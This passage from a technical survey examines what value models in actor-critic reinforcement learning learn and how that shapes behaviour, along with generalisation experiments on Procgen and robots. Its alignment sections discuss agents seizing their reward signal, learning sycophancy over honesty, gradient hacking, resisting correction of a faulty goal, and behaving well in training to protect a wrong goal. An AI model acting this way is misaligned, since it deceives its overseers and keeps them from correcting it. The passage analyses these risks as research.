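Herd also describes how designers might do it. They would prompt the agent to think about, say, human flourishing, then press what he calls the "set value to max" button, which would strengthen the connections from the representations active at that moment to the value model. He thinks this would be much better than rewarding good behaviour and guessing what the agent had learned from it. Designers would still have to decide what to ask for and find the right representations, and he worries that the agent's values could shift once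 it was out of their control.

A commenter on Herd's post objected that most people don't want heroin, even though it would produce a lot of reward in their brains. The commenter attributed this aversion to the actor, which has learned over a lifetime to avoid the drug, so someone who examined only the reward circuitry would miss it. The commenter added that the critic also contains temporary nudges, which lead a learner step by step towards useful habits but aren't things the learner ultimately values. For example, a child may be pleased by praise for holding a pencil correctly, but the praise is meant to get the child writing.

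Herd replied that both parts hold the information. If people think about what heroin would do to their lives, the critic gives those consequences a very low score, and they decide against it. If the consequences don't occur to them, the forecast of pleasure may lead them to take it. He concluded that the critic is "in charge, minus generalization errors".

The heroin example partly confuses reward with value, since a critic that has never encountered heroin has no experience to predict its effects from. The point about nudges is harder to answer. The courier's value model gives the middle of the bridge a value of 10, though nobody cares about the bridge itself. A value model's output doesn't distinguish ends from means, so a designer who looks at the highest-scoring states may find only useful places to pass through. Herd's exception for generalization errors is also large, because these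 errors occur when an agent carries habits into new conditions. His claim can't hold for every actor-critic agent, since some use the value model only as a baseline and many run without it after training.

Another commenter doubted that a critic could safely learn to value abstract ideas, because the agent could then reward itself just by thinking about them. Herd answered that real rewards would correct this. An animal that daydreams about meat still gets hungry, and its critic learns that daydreams don't lead to food. This correction requires the value model to keep learning, so it wouldn't protect an agent whose value model is frozen.

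### A good reward and a bad value model

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, agrees that what a model-based actor-critic agent is trying to do depends mainly on its value model, but he sees this as a source of danger. In a program like the chess version of AlphaZero, the reward is written into the code, but the agent compares plans by their learned value, which can differ from the reward. A code comment saying that the value function is supposed to predict reward has no effect on what the network learns. Training adjusts the network's initially random weights, and the resulting weights determine which plans look good. Byrnes expects the value model to predict reward fairly accurately in familiar conditions and probably inaccurately elsewhere, with exceptions in both cases.

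So even a perfect reward function would not guarantee the right goal. Designers may reward the wrong behaviour, which alignment researchers call a failure of *outer alignment*. They may also reward the right behaviour when the agent did it for the wrong reason, which is a failure of *inner alignment* and can lead to goal misgeneralization. Suppose a person presses a button whenever the agent does well. An agent that values the person's approval and one that values the button being pressed earn the same rewards until one of the agents finds a way to press the button.

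In the same discussion, another participant argued that the phrase "inner alignment" makes the problem sound too simple, as if the agent only had to absorb a correct reward. Many different goals fit the training rewards equally well and differ only in situations that never came up in training, so the rewards can't determine which goal is correct in those situations. The participant also expected capable agents to reflect on their goals and revise them. If they do, the value model at the end of training is only a starting point, and inspecting it would reveal less about the agent's later behaviour than Byrnes's account suggests.

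In *What Values May an AI Learn?*, Simon Skade (2026) considers what an imaginary chatbot's value model might learn. The actor proposes a reply, and the world model predicts how the user will respond. The value model scores the reply using the world model's internal representations. If the score is high, the chatbot sends the reply. Otherwise, the actor tries again. After a reply is sent, a person gives a reward based on how helpful, harmless and honest it looks.

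The value model could learn to score honesty, as its designers hope, by comparing the reply with what the world model represents as true. It could also learn to score agreement with the user, by comparing the reply with what the world model represents the user as believing, which is about equally simple. If the user is right about 90 questions out of 100 and rewards every answer that matches his own view, a value model that scores truth predicts the reward correctly 90 times and one that scores agreement predicts it correctly all 100 times, so training favours scoring agreement.

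Skade expects the same problem with other good qualities, because human feedback contains predictable mistakes and a value model predicts reward better if it learns the mistakes too. He describes several things that it might come to score highly:

- Replies that the user will believe, whether or not they are true.
- Reward itself, or something closely tied to it. A powerful agent with this goal might seize control of its own reward signal.
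- A patchwork of patterns that predicted reward in training but match no human concept, so that nobody could foresee which options would score highest in new conditions.
- Real helpfulness, but in a form that gives no clear answer about what a far more intelligent agent should do.

He warns against assuming that training will find the solution a person would think of first. His example, from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected groups of insects for low numbers. The adults started eating eggs and larvae, rather than restraining their breeding as some biologists had imagined animals would under such selection.

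One remedy Skade mentions is to teach good values early and then stop training the value model before it learns to value reward directly. Freezing would then be a safety measure, but an agent whose value model stopped learning before the bridge closed would keep walking onto it.

In the discussion under Skade's essay, one commenter noted that a world model learns from rich data such as images, which push it towards concepts that people share, whereas a value model learns from a single number at a time and has much less to constrain it. Another replied that these numbers can convey a lot over a whole training run if a capable judge assigns them, and that developers have begun to use language models to judge replies against detailed written criteria. Better judging would shrink the gap between what is true and what earns reward, but it would not reveal what the value model had learned about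 situations the judge never saw.

Skade's chatbot is deliberately simple. He notes that current language models have no separate actor, critic and world model, and that they start from human text, which probably helps explain why they mostly behave well. His argument is about a value model that doesn't start from human text.

### Two parts with different goals

In a discussion of how an agent might keep its goals through further training, Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, questioned whether the actor and the critic must share a goal. Suppose PPO has trained an agent to find dogs. Another participant argued that, to avoid being changed, the agent only has to do as well as the value model expects, not find as many dogs as possible. The average temporal-difference error is then zero, and the policy stays as it is.

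Ngo replied that this depends on how the two parts are related, and said that he was confused about how to reason about it. He described three cases:

- If the actor and the critic are *separate networks*, the critic will most likely recognise that coasting earns less than looking for dogs, and training will change the policy.
- If they are *two copies of the same model*, the answer depends on whether their goals refer to themselves. Two copies that each want to see dogs have different goals, while two copies that want dogs to be seen by anyone have the same one. It also depends on how easily the copies can coordinate.
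- If they are *two outputs of one network*, they may act as a single agent. The value output might then stop matching past rewards, and the two together could steer their own training in strange directions, which alignment researchers call *gradient hacking*.

Suppose the policy and the value model are separate networks, looking for dogs returns 9, coasting returns 5, and the agent looks for dogs 10% of the time. An accurate value model predicts an average return of 5.4, so coasting has an advantage of −0.4 and looking for dogs has an advantage of +3.6. Training therefore makes the agent look for dogs more often. But if the agent always coasts, the average return is 5, coasting has an advantage of zero, and training doesn't change the policy. A separate value model can therefore correct the policy only if the agent sometimes tries the alternative.

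Ordinary training also works against collusion between the value model and the policy, because a forecast that shielded the policy from updates would produce prediction errors, which training would correct. Collusion could last only if the network could influence how training changed it. Ngo raised this possibility but gave no example of a network that does it.

The policy and value model can also disagree in a milder way without collusion, because two networks can learn from the same experience and still generalise differently. For example, the delivery robot's policy might have learned to go through blue doors while its value model learned to recognise a mail room, and this difference would not show in the training building.

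### Search and habit

How much such a disagreement matters depends on which part makes the decision. Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes two ways of arriving at one. *Direct optimisation* works out an answer for the situation at hand, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. *Amortised optimisation* learns a mapping from situations to answers in advance and then just applies it. If U(s,a) scores action a in state s, and f is a network with parameters φ, then

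direct: a = the action with the highest U(s,a), found by a new search in each state

amortised: a = f(s; φ), with φ fitted beforehand to many earlier cases

The term "amortised" comes from accounting. Training takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over every later use. The actor and the critic in an ordinary actor-critic agent are both amortised in this sense. The agent optimises directly only if it also searches for the plan that the value model scores highest.

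Millidge expects advanced AI to combine the two methods but rely mostly on amortised optimisation. Search is slow, and it works poorly with large numbers of possible actions, chance events and hidden information. A learned policy can narrow the search to promising actions, and a learned value model can score a position without following every line to the end. The Go program AlphaGo worked this way. People also seem to combine the two methods, acting from habit in familiar tasks and planning in new and difficult ones.

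He thinks the two methods differ in safety. With enough computing power, a direct optimiser can behave in ways completely unlike its past behaviour, so its safety depends entirely on what it maximises. An amortised agent tends to stay close to what it did in training. If its training data contain little dangerous behaviour, more computing power should make it safer by helping it imitate those data more accurately. Sudden jumps in ability are also less likely. Its designers can influence its goals through the choice of data as well as the reward.

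Commenters on Millidge's essay challenged this reassurance in several ways:

- Learning a distribution is not harmless in itself, because almost any behaviour, including a dangerous one, can be described as a distribution to learn.
- In reinforcement learning, extra computing power usually goes into collecting more experience. The data may then come to include the very behaviour that a search would have found.
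- Smooth improvement on familiar data doesn't show how an agent will behave on unfamiliar data.
- People can build a searching agent on top of an amortised model.

Millidge himself said that training might produce a search process inside the network, though he thought the networks of the time were poorly suited to search because each calculation has a fixed length. He noted that a language model could get around this by writing intermediate steps and reading them back. Language models now routinely write long reasoning before they answer, so the fixed length is less of an obstacle than it was in 2022.

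Search also makes mistakes in the goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with a learned world model and scores its plans with a learned reward model. Improving the world model would probably reduce capability failures. But if the scores are systematically wrong, it could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. The same reasoning applies when a value model supplies the scores. A delivery robot that values blue doors may get lost on the way to a closet with a blue door if its map is poor, but with a good map it will deliver all the mail there.

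The same paper gives a reason to doubt that removing the value model would remove the goal. Ngo and colleagues cite experiments in which model-free agents showed signs of planning internally. In one, networks trained to drive a simulated racing car also learned, as a by-product, to predict the outcomes of their actions. Ngo and colleagues consider the extent of such planning an open question. If a policy can represent outcomes and plan towards them, it can hold a goal of its own.

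### Judging changes to itself

An agent that plans well enough might discover that it can change its own goals or policy. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that it would choose to keep its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still pursues it. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a version of this for an agent that modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases the value it expects. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, then showed that the conclusion depends on how the agent calculates value.

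In their model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. A *utility function*, u, scores each moment between 0 and 1 and serves as the reward. The agent's value function is the expected discounted sum of these scores. These values are calculated exactly rather than learned, so one can study the choice of goal without estimation error.

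Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent's normal play scores 0.6 per step on average, for a discounted total of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. After the change, the agent would no longer care about winning, and its play would score 0.1 per step under the original utility function.

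| Value function | Scores the future with | Expects future moves from | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Present or changed policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Changed policy | 6 | 1.5 |

The *hedonistic* agent makes the change because it would then give itself a perfect score at every step, for the maximum total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The *ignorant* agent assumes that it will keep playing well whatever it does to itself, so it is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident. The *realistic* agent recognises that it would play badly after the change, which is bad by its present standard. By that standard it would get 0.6 for the current step and 0.9 × 1 for everything after that, or 1.5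 in total, so it does not change its goal.

The proof for the realistic agent is by induction. Suppose the current policy is optimal under the original utility function, and the agent considers switching to a policy that would act worse after some observation that could occur. Switching then has strictly lower expected value, so the agent doesn't switch. The next policy is therefore also optimal, and the same argument applies to the one after it. Hibbard had already shown that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, and Everitt and colleagues showed that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes.

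Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model, because an agent that updates its values by a fixed rule is still following that rule. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an actor-critic agent will keep its goal through training. An agent that learns from whatever reward arrives is closer to the hedonistic case, and Everitt and colleagues warn that such agents have an incentive to modify themselves. In a later method, Modification-Considering Value Learning, a learning agent uses its current values to judge possible changes to itself. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program to make it report false wins.

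Keeping the original goal is also good only if that goal was right. A realistic agent with a faulty utility function will resist correction. If its designers meant it to learn its goal gradually, it may stop learning, and it may stop exploring because exploration lowers the return it expects. Ngo and colleagues describe a related danger in training, where an agent with the wrong long-term goal behaves well because high reward makes training less likely to change that goal.

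Even the guarantee for realistic agents requires perfect choices. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent whose choices may cost it up to ε in expected discounted return. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ from the first step, so the agent may accept a change that will later cost as much as

δ = ε / γ^(t−1)

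up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the permitted loss reaches that maximum of 10 after 66 steps. An agent that chooses perfectly but has a utility function that is off by 0.01 can lose at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs. Both figures are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that an agent need not do this badly. A learned value model could cause either kind of error: it might consistently represent a slightly wrong goal, or its mistakes might vary from state to state and fit no single goal.

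### Telling the views apart

A simple test would be to put the delivery robot in a building where the mail room has a grey door and a closet has a blue one, then compare the value model's scores with where the robot goes.

| Highest score | Robot goes to | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Mail room | Mail room | Both parts kept the intended goal in this test |
| Closet | Closet | The value model learned the wrong goal, as Byrnes and Skade fear, or both parts did |
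| Mail room | Closet | The policy has a different goal from the value model |
| Closet | Mail room | The policy has the intended goal, and further training on these scores could spoil it |

The value model and the policy may have learned the same thing independently, so agreement between them doesn't show that the value model is in control. To find out, researchers would have to change the value model alone. If the robot changes its destination immediately, the value model directs its choices. If it changes only after more training, the value model shapes its habits, which is the other half of Herd's claim. If it never changes, the policy holds the goal by itself. Researchers can distinguish nudges and means from ends by cutting the link between those nudges or means and reward. A robot that values corridors because they lead to mail rooms should lose interest in a corridor once it knows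 the corridor is a dead end.

To test Millidge's distinction, researchers must vary the amount of search while keeping the learned parts fixed. If he is right, more search should take the agent further from its behaviour in training, and a flawed value model should then do more harm. To test Ngo's cases, they must compare agents that have separate networks with agents that have a shared one, and check whether the shared network's forecasts drift away from the rewards it receives. In all of these tests, researchers need the value model's scores as well as the agent's behaviour. The CoinRun agents ran to the end of the level, which shows what their policies pursued but not whether their value models scored the coin or the end of the level higher.

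## Experiments on unseen levels and tasks

Designers usually deploy only the policy, so the value model can contribute in new situations only through its influence on the policy's parameters during training. Its value estimates affect which actions training encourages, as they did for the can-collecting robot. If the policy and the value model share a network, learning to predict value also shapes the *features*, the network's internal summary of an observation, which the policy uses to choose actions. Most experiments on unseen situations have focused on the features.

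### The Procgen test

These experiments usually use Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which a program generates levels from numbers called seeds. Levels of the same game differ in layout, background and the placement of enemies, but the aim stays the same. In the standard test, an agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps. Researchers then stop the training and test the policy on levels from other seeds. An agent that has memorised its 200 levels will do badly on the new ones. Researchers usually express the agent's score on each game as a percentage of PPO's and average the percentages across games.

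Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that predicting value encourages memorisation more than choosing actions does. Their example is two levels of the game Ninja that begin with the same arrangement of platform and bombs on different backgrounds. The best move in both is to go right, but a PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. The only reward is 10 at the goal, so with γ = 0.999, a common setting on Procgen, the opening states are worth about 9.77 and 9.52. Because the goal is out of sight, a value model can predict both values correctly only by recognising the level, for example from its background colour. If the policy shares a network with the value model, it may come to rely on the same features and then act badly when the background is new.

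Raileanu and Fergus found signs of this memorisation. In one Ninja level, the value predicted by a PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly as the agent approached the goal, as if it had memorised how many steps were left. An agent trained on 10,000 levels didn't show this pattern, and it predicted value less accurately but did better on new levels. These results fit the argument but don't prove it, because training on more levels could improve the policy and make value harder to predict for separate reasons.

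### Separating and delaying value learning

Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) found in *Phasic Policy Gradient* that PPO learned much worse on Procgen when the policy and value model had separate networks. The policy's updates are noisy, and an agent learning from images seems to need the steadier signal from value prediction to learn useful features.

Their method, PPG, keeps that signal but limits how often it reaches the policy network:

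1. For 32 rounds, the agent trains separate policy and value networks much as PPO would.
2. It then trains an extra output on the policy network to predict value, using the data from all 32 rounds. A penalty keeps the policy's action probabilities close to what they were.
3. The cycle repeats. The extra output has no use except to improve the policy network's features.

PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly every game. The policy did best with one pass over each batch, while extra value training helped up to about six passes. Running step 2 too often made performance worse. A one-network version that stopped value learning from changing the shared layers during step 1 did almost as well as the two-network version, so the timing of value learning seems to matter more than the number of networks.

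Cobbe and colleagues measured speed of learning, not performance on unseen levels. Evidence on unseen levels came from a 2020 competition. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that the top two teams in the generalisation category both used variants of PPG. The entries also made other changes, such as altering the training images, so the ranking does not isolate PPG's effect.

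In Raileanu and Fergus's method, DAAC, the policy network learns to predict advantages, while a separate network learns V. In Ninja, the advantage of going right depends much less on the length of the level than the value does, so predicting advantages requires less information about which level is being played. A second version, IDAAC, also trains the policy's features so that another network cannot determine from them which of two moments in an episode came first.

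DAAC and IDAAC did better than PPG on new levels, scoring 162.3 and 163.7 against 152.2, but worse on the training levels, where they scored 131.0 and 132.2 against 144.5. The difference between DAAC and IDAAC is much smaller than the variation between training runs, which was about 6 points, so the extra training in IDAAC may have added nothing.

Raileanu and Fergus also changed one part of DAAC at a time on four games. Test scores fell when the policy network predicted value instead of advantage, even though a separate network still supplied the value estimates. They also fell when a single network predicted both value and advantage. These comparisons isolate how value learning affects the policy's features, but they don't show what a value model adds overall because every agent had one.

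In *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Moon, Lee and Song (2022) found that giving the value model its own network does not stop it from memorising. They compared the parameter changes that different states required in PPG's separate value network. As the number of training levels rose towards 200, these changes agreed less, which suggests that the network was learning states one by one instead of a general rule.

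Their method, DCPG, returns to a single network but updates the value model less often and with more data. Between these updates, a penalty holds its forecasts steady while the policy improves. Because the forecasts lag behind the policy, they are slightly too low early in training. Moon and colleagues had also tried lowering the forecasts directly, with a smaller discount factor or a penalty on large values. Both helped at first, but the forecasts then levelled off too soon. A further version, DDCPG, learns to recognise which actions and next states belong together.

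| Method | Where value learning happens | Test score, Raileanu and Fergus | Test score, Moon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Shared network, at every update | 100 | 100 |
| DAAC | Separate network | 162.3 | 136.7 |
| IDAAC | Separate network | 163.7 | not tested |
| PPG | Separate network, plus occasional training of the policy's features | 152.2 | 160.3 |
| DCPG | Shared network, at intervals | not tested | 184.5 |
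| DDCPG | Shared network, at intervals | not tested | 202.2 |

DAAC beat PPG in one set of tests and lost to it in the other. Differences in tuning may explain this, because Moon and colleagues used the same settings for every game, whereas the original DAAC experiments used different settings for different games.

The averages also overstate the typical gain because two games raise them. DDCPG scored 25.9 on BigFish, where PPO scored 3.4, and 9.0 on Dodgeball, where PPO scored 1.9. Without them, its average would be about 143. On the median game it beat PPO by about a third, and on CoinRun it did slightly worse.

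Delayed value learning could help through the advantages or through the features. To separate these effects, Moon and colleagues gave DCPG an additional, fully trained value network to calculate the advantages, so that the delayed value model affected only the features. This version still did better than PPG on new levels of four games, which suggests that much of the benefit came through the features.

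*DNA* (Aitchison and Sweetser, 2022) gives another reason to separate the policy and value networks. It found that the noise in updates, relative to the useful signal, was 12.6 times greater for the policy than for the value model. In a shared network, the noisy policy updates can disturb value learning. DNA therefore trains two networks with different batch sizes, then trains an extra output on the policy network to copy the value network's predictions. This method outscored PPO and PPG on a set of five Atari games. The agents were tested on the same games they trained on, so the results show better learning but not better performance in new situations.

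### What each network stores

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) examined the features directly by estimating the *mutual information* between them and several other quantities, which is how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about each quantity. The percentages compare PPO agents with separate networks to PPO agents with a shared network on Procgen.

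| What the features reveal | Policy network | Value network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return that will follow | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two successive moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are successive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain the split with the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent can act well knowing only whether to accept or reject the part in front of it, but to predict value it needs to know how many parts are left, which differs from level to level. The most compact features for one job are not enough for the other, so a shared network of limited size may not learn the best features for both.

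They also give a limit on how much an agent can lose when it moves from its training levels to the full range of levels:

loss in return ≤ √(2D²I / n)

Here n is the number of training levels, I is the mutual information between the policy's features and the level, and D is twice the largest possible value. If returns cannot exceed 10, D = 20. With 200 levels and I = 1, the loss is at most 2. Reducing I by 20%, as separation did, lowers the limit only to about 1.8. The formula supports the idea that recognising levels is risky, but it doesn't show that the 20% reduction explains much of the improvement in scores.

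Separate networks have more parameters in total, which might have explained their success. Garcin and colleagues tested this and found that separate networks still did better than a shared network with four times as many parameters. This is hard to reconcile with the poor results that Cobbe and colleagues got from separate networks. Differences in tuning may be responsible.

The same experiments help explain why PPG can benefit from value prediction in the policy network while DAAC benefits from removing it. Training the policy's features to predict value improved performance only when the batches were large and varied. PPG's batches combine data from 32 rounds, so a feature that predicts value across many levels is more useful than one that identifies a single level. Garcin and colleagues suggest that whether the policy network's features apply across levels matters more than what the network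 learns to predict.

The +37% in the table is surprising because nothing trains the separate policy network to predict value. Garcin and colleagues traced it to the data. PPO normally uses the value model as more than a baseline, so the value model can affect which states the policy visits by influencing its updates. The policy came to visit states where the observations reveal more about value. The policy network extracted about the same share of this information as before, but there was more to extract.

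This influence can be harmful. Some extra training objectives improved the value model's predictions but led the agent to collect less useful data, and the policy got worse. A more accurate value model therefore does not guarantee a better policy, even when the two have separate networks. Researchers have not settled on one design. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still presents sharing a network as a trade-off because it saves computation but can favour value prediction at the policy's expense, or the reverse.

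### Other kinds of change

A policy that succeeds on new Procgen levels may still fail with a faulty camera or on a slippery floor. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos et al., 2026) classifies shifts by which part of the interaction changes. The parts include observations, dynamics, reward, the starting state and the *policy implementation*, which is the hardware and software that turn the policy's output into an action. The taxonomy also records whether the change happens between training and use, during continued learning, or both.

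The boundaries between these kinds of change are stricter than everyday language suggests. Repainting a room before the robot starts work changes the starting state, because the camera still records the room in the same way. Tilting the camera changes the observations. Lights that move while the robot works change the dynamics.

Wibowo and colleagues collected results from an earlier benchmark that show how much the type of change can matter to an unchanged policy. A PPO policy for a simulated running robot scored 5,751 in its training conditions. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced the score to 901 when added to the observations and to 3,790 when added to the actions. The same amount of noise may not be equally disruptive in both places, so the figures don't show that observation changes are worse in general.

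Wibowo and colleagues also ran their own experiment on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one target. They changed one component after 250 episodes and let the agents keep learning for 150 more. DQN (deep Q-network) has a value model but no separate policy, while A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO have both. The scores below are averages over five runs. They range from 0 to 1 and combine average success, final success and speed of recovery.

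| Component | Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent starts on the right instead of at the bottom | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observations | Agent's view shifts by one square in each direction | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Dynamics | Obstacles begin to move | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward | Moves cost more, while targets and collisions count for less | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |
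| Policy implementation | Rounding of the numbers used to choose actions | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |

No method was best for every change. DQN performed well with moving obstacles but badly with a new starting side, and PPO did best when the view shifted. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The agents had also reached different stages of learning. Just before the change, DQN succeeded in about 96% of episodes and PPO in about 73%, so some of PPO's later improvement may have happened even without the change.

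The experiment mainly measures adaptation, not how well an unchanged policy performs. Wibowo and colleagues report an immediate effect, from the last episode before the change to the first one after it. However, they average success over the previous 50 episodes, so one episode can move the average by at most 0.02, and even an agent that failed completely after the change would show almost no immediate drop.

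The results also don't show whether having a value model helps, because all three agents have one. DQN lacks a separate policy, but it differs from A2C and PPO in other ways too. For example, it learns repeatedly from stored experience, while they learn from recent experience.

### Training without a value model

To find out what a value model adds, researchers would have to compare an agent that learns from value estimates with one that doesn't, keeping the policy network, data and rewards the same. Existing comparisons usually change something else as well.

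*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2023) compared agents that learn from fixed records. Some used offline reinforcement learning, which typically trains a value model on the recorded rewards. Others used behavioural cloning, which ignores the rewards and imitates the recorded actions. The researchers tested the agents on new Procgen levels and on new written instructions in a simulated online shop. When the records came from many levels, behavioural cloning generally did better on new levels than offline reinforcement learning. Making the records more varied also helped more than adding similar ones.

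Behavioural cloning uses neither a value model nor rewards, so this comparison can't separate their effects, but it does show that the agents with both did worse. A value model trained on a few levels can memorise them, and it can't correct its mistakes when it learns only from fixed records. Agents that learned by acting in the games did better than any of the agents that learned from records, so the result doesn't count against value models in general.

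*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result for robots. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually train one by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates demonstrations. Liu and colleagues compared this with PPO training in simulation. The policies trained with PPO coped better with unfamiliar objects and instructions, and with changes to how the robot had to carry out the task, such as new starting positions. The two methods were about equally robust to changes in appearance.

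The PPO agent received rewards for success and practised recovering from its own mistakes, while the imitating agent saw only demonstrations. Either difference might explain PPO's advantage over imitation in new situations, without any contribution from the value model.

Liu and colleagues' comparison of PPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimization) comes closer to isolating the effect of the value model. Both methods learn from rewards and fresh attempts, but GRPO replaces the value model with the average result of a group of attempts at the same task. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25. Each action then gets a score of +0.75 in a successful attempt or −0.25 in a failed one, before any rescaling. If the robot fails because it grasps an object well and then drops it, GRPO discourages both the grasp and the drop. An accurate value model would forecast a higher return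 after the grasp and a lower one after the drop, so PPO could encourage the grasp and discourage the drop.

PPO was the more effective of the two methods in their experiments, which is some evidence that a value model helps with tasks with many steps. The methods also differ in how they collect and scale their training data, so the value model may not account for the whole difference. A policy that has learned its training tasks better will often do better on new tasks too, so researchers would need to compare policies that perform equally well in training to show that a value model specifically improves generalisation.

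## Experiments that change behaviour in use with a frozen value model

One way to compare policies that perform equally well in training is to test a single policy twice, once alone and once with its value model. Several groups of researchers have done this by keeping the frozen value model after training and using its estimates to change what the agent does in the second test.

Using a frozen value model to change behaviour can work only if the model contains something useful that the policy has not learned. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that it often does.

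### Where policies fall short of their value models

Park and colleagues studied agents that learn from fixed records. When such agents did badly, researchers usually blamed an inaccurate value model. Park and colleagues considered whether policy extraction might instead make poor use of what the value model had learned, or whether the policy might act badly in states that the records didn't cover.

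To test the first explanation, they varied the amount of data for value learning and the amount for policy extraction separately, in 15,488 training runs across eight simulated environments. They used only methods that finish training the value model before they train the policy, so several policies could learn from the same value model. They compared three ways of extracting a policy:

- *Weighted imitation* copies the recorded actions and gives each one a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage.
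- *Constrained gradient ascent* follows the slope of Q, as DDPG does, but adds a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.
- *Sampling* draws several actions from a policy that imitates the records and takes the one with the highest Q.

The choice of extraction method often mattered more than the choice of value-learning method. On one simulated walking task, the three extraction methods scored 99, 191 and 140 with the same value-learning method. Switching to another value-learning method changed the best score only from 191 to 193. The main exception was a large maze with rare rewards, where all three extraction methods scored between 12 and 24 with one value-learning method and zero with the other. Constrained gradient ascent did at least as well as weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings.

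Weighted imitation makes poor use of the value model partly because its actions stay within the range of the recorded ones. If a motor works best at 3 volts but the records stop at 2.5, weighted imitation can't go past 2.5, while gradient ascent can go a little further. A few records can also get nearly all the weight. If the exponents for two actions are 10 and 2, the first gets e⁸ (about 3,000) times the weight of the second.

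Park and colleagues tested the second explanation on six tasks. They trained agents on records, then let them continue learning by acting in the environment. Throughout, they measured how far the policy's actions were from an expert's in states from the training records, states from held-out records, and states the policy itself visited. In many of the environments, further training reduced the error in the states the policy visited and left the other two errors flat. The error in visited states was also the best predictor of performance. The agents already acted about as well as they could in states like those in the records, so their failures came mainly from unfamiliar states their own actions had led them into. Kakade and Langford's "measure mismatch" describes the same problem.

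Park and colleagues acknowledge that these errors are imperfect measures, because an action can differ from the expert's and still be good. But a further experiment also showed that errors on the records can fail to reveal the problem. When they rewrote a maze agent's coordinates in a different form, without changing the information, the agent performed substantially better. Its errors on the records hardly changed, while its errors in the states it visited fell.

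One remedy is to collect more varied records, which generally helped even when the recorded actions were worse. The other is to use the value model in the new states.

### Adjusting the action or the policy

Park and colleagues proposed two ways of doing this. The simpler one is *on-the-fly policy extraction*, or OPEX. The policy proposes an action a, and the agent moves it a little way up the slope of the frozen value model before acting:

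a ← a + β∇ₐQ(s,a)

Suppose Q(s,a) = −(a − 3)², so the best voltage is 3, and the policy proposes 2 volts. The slope of Q at 2 is +2, so with β = 0.1 the agent applies 2.2 volts. The policy doesn't change, so if the agent returns to the same state, the policy proposes 2 volts again and OPEX makes the same correction.

The second method, *test-time training*, changes the policy's parameters so that the correction lasts. It maximises

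E[Q(s, μ(s)) − β D_KL(π_off ‖ π)]

Here μ(s) is the policy's average action, and π_off is the policy at the end of its training on the records. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The average over states includes both recorded states and states from the test. For two bell curves with a spread of 1, the penalty is β/2 times the squared distance between their centres. In the motor example, a policy that starts at 2 volts would end up at 2.5 volts with β = 2, and at 3 volts with no penalty.

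Both methods improved performance on many of the eight tasks that Park and colleagues tested, often by a wide margin. However, the starting policies were trained with weighted imitation, which was often the weakest of the three extraction methods. Some of the gain may therefore have come from correcting poor extraction in familiar states rather than from better behaviour in unfamiliar ones.

The right size of correction also varied greatly between tasks. Park and colleagues set β, which controls the size of OPEX's correction, to 0.0003 on a kitchen task and to 1 on two walking and running tasks. A robot that receives no rewards in use cannot directly find the right setting.

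The tests also left the environments unchanged, so although the agents met states that were missing from their records, their actions had the same effects as before. Changed dynamics are a harder test of a frozen value model.

### Adapting a robot without rewards

Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, tested this on walking robots. In most of their experiments, they trained a policy and a value model for the Go2, a four-legged robot, in simulation on flat ground. They then put a weight on its calf or torso, or moved it to rough or slippery ground. During the test, the policy kept changing while the value model stayed frozen. They recorded rewards to measure performance, but the adaptation method never used them.

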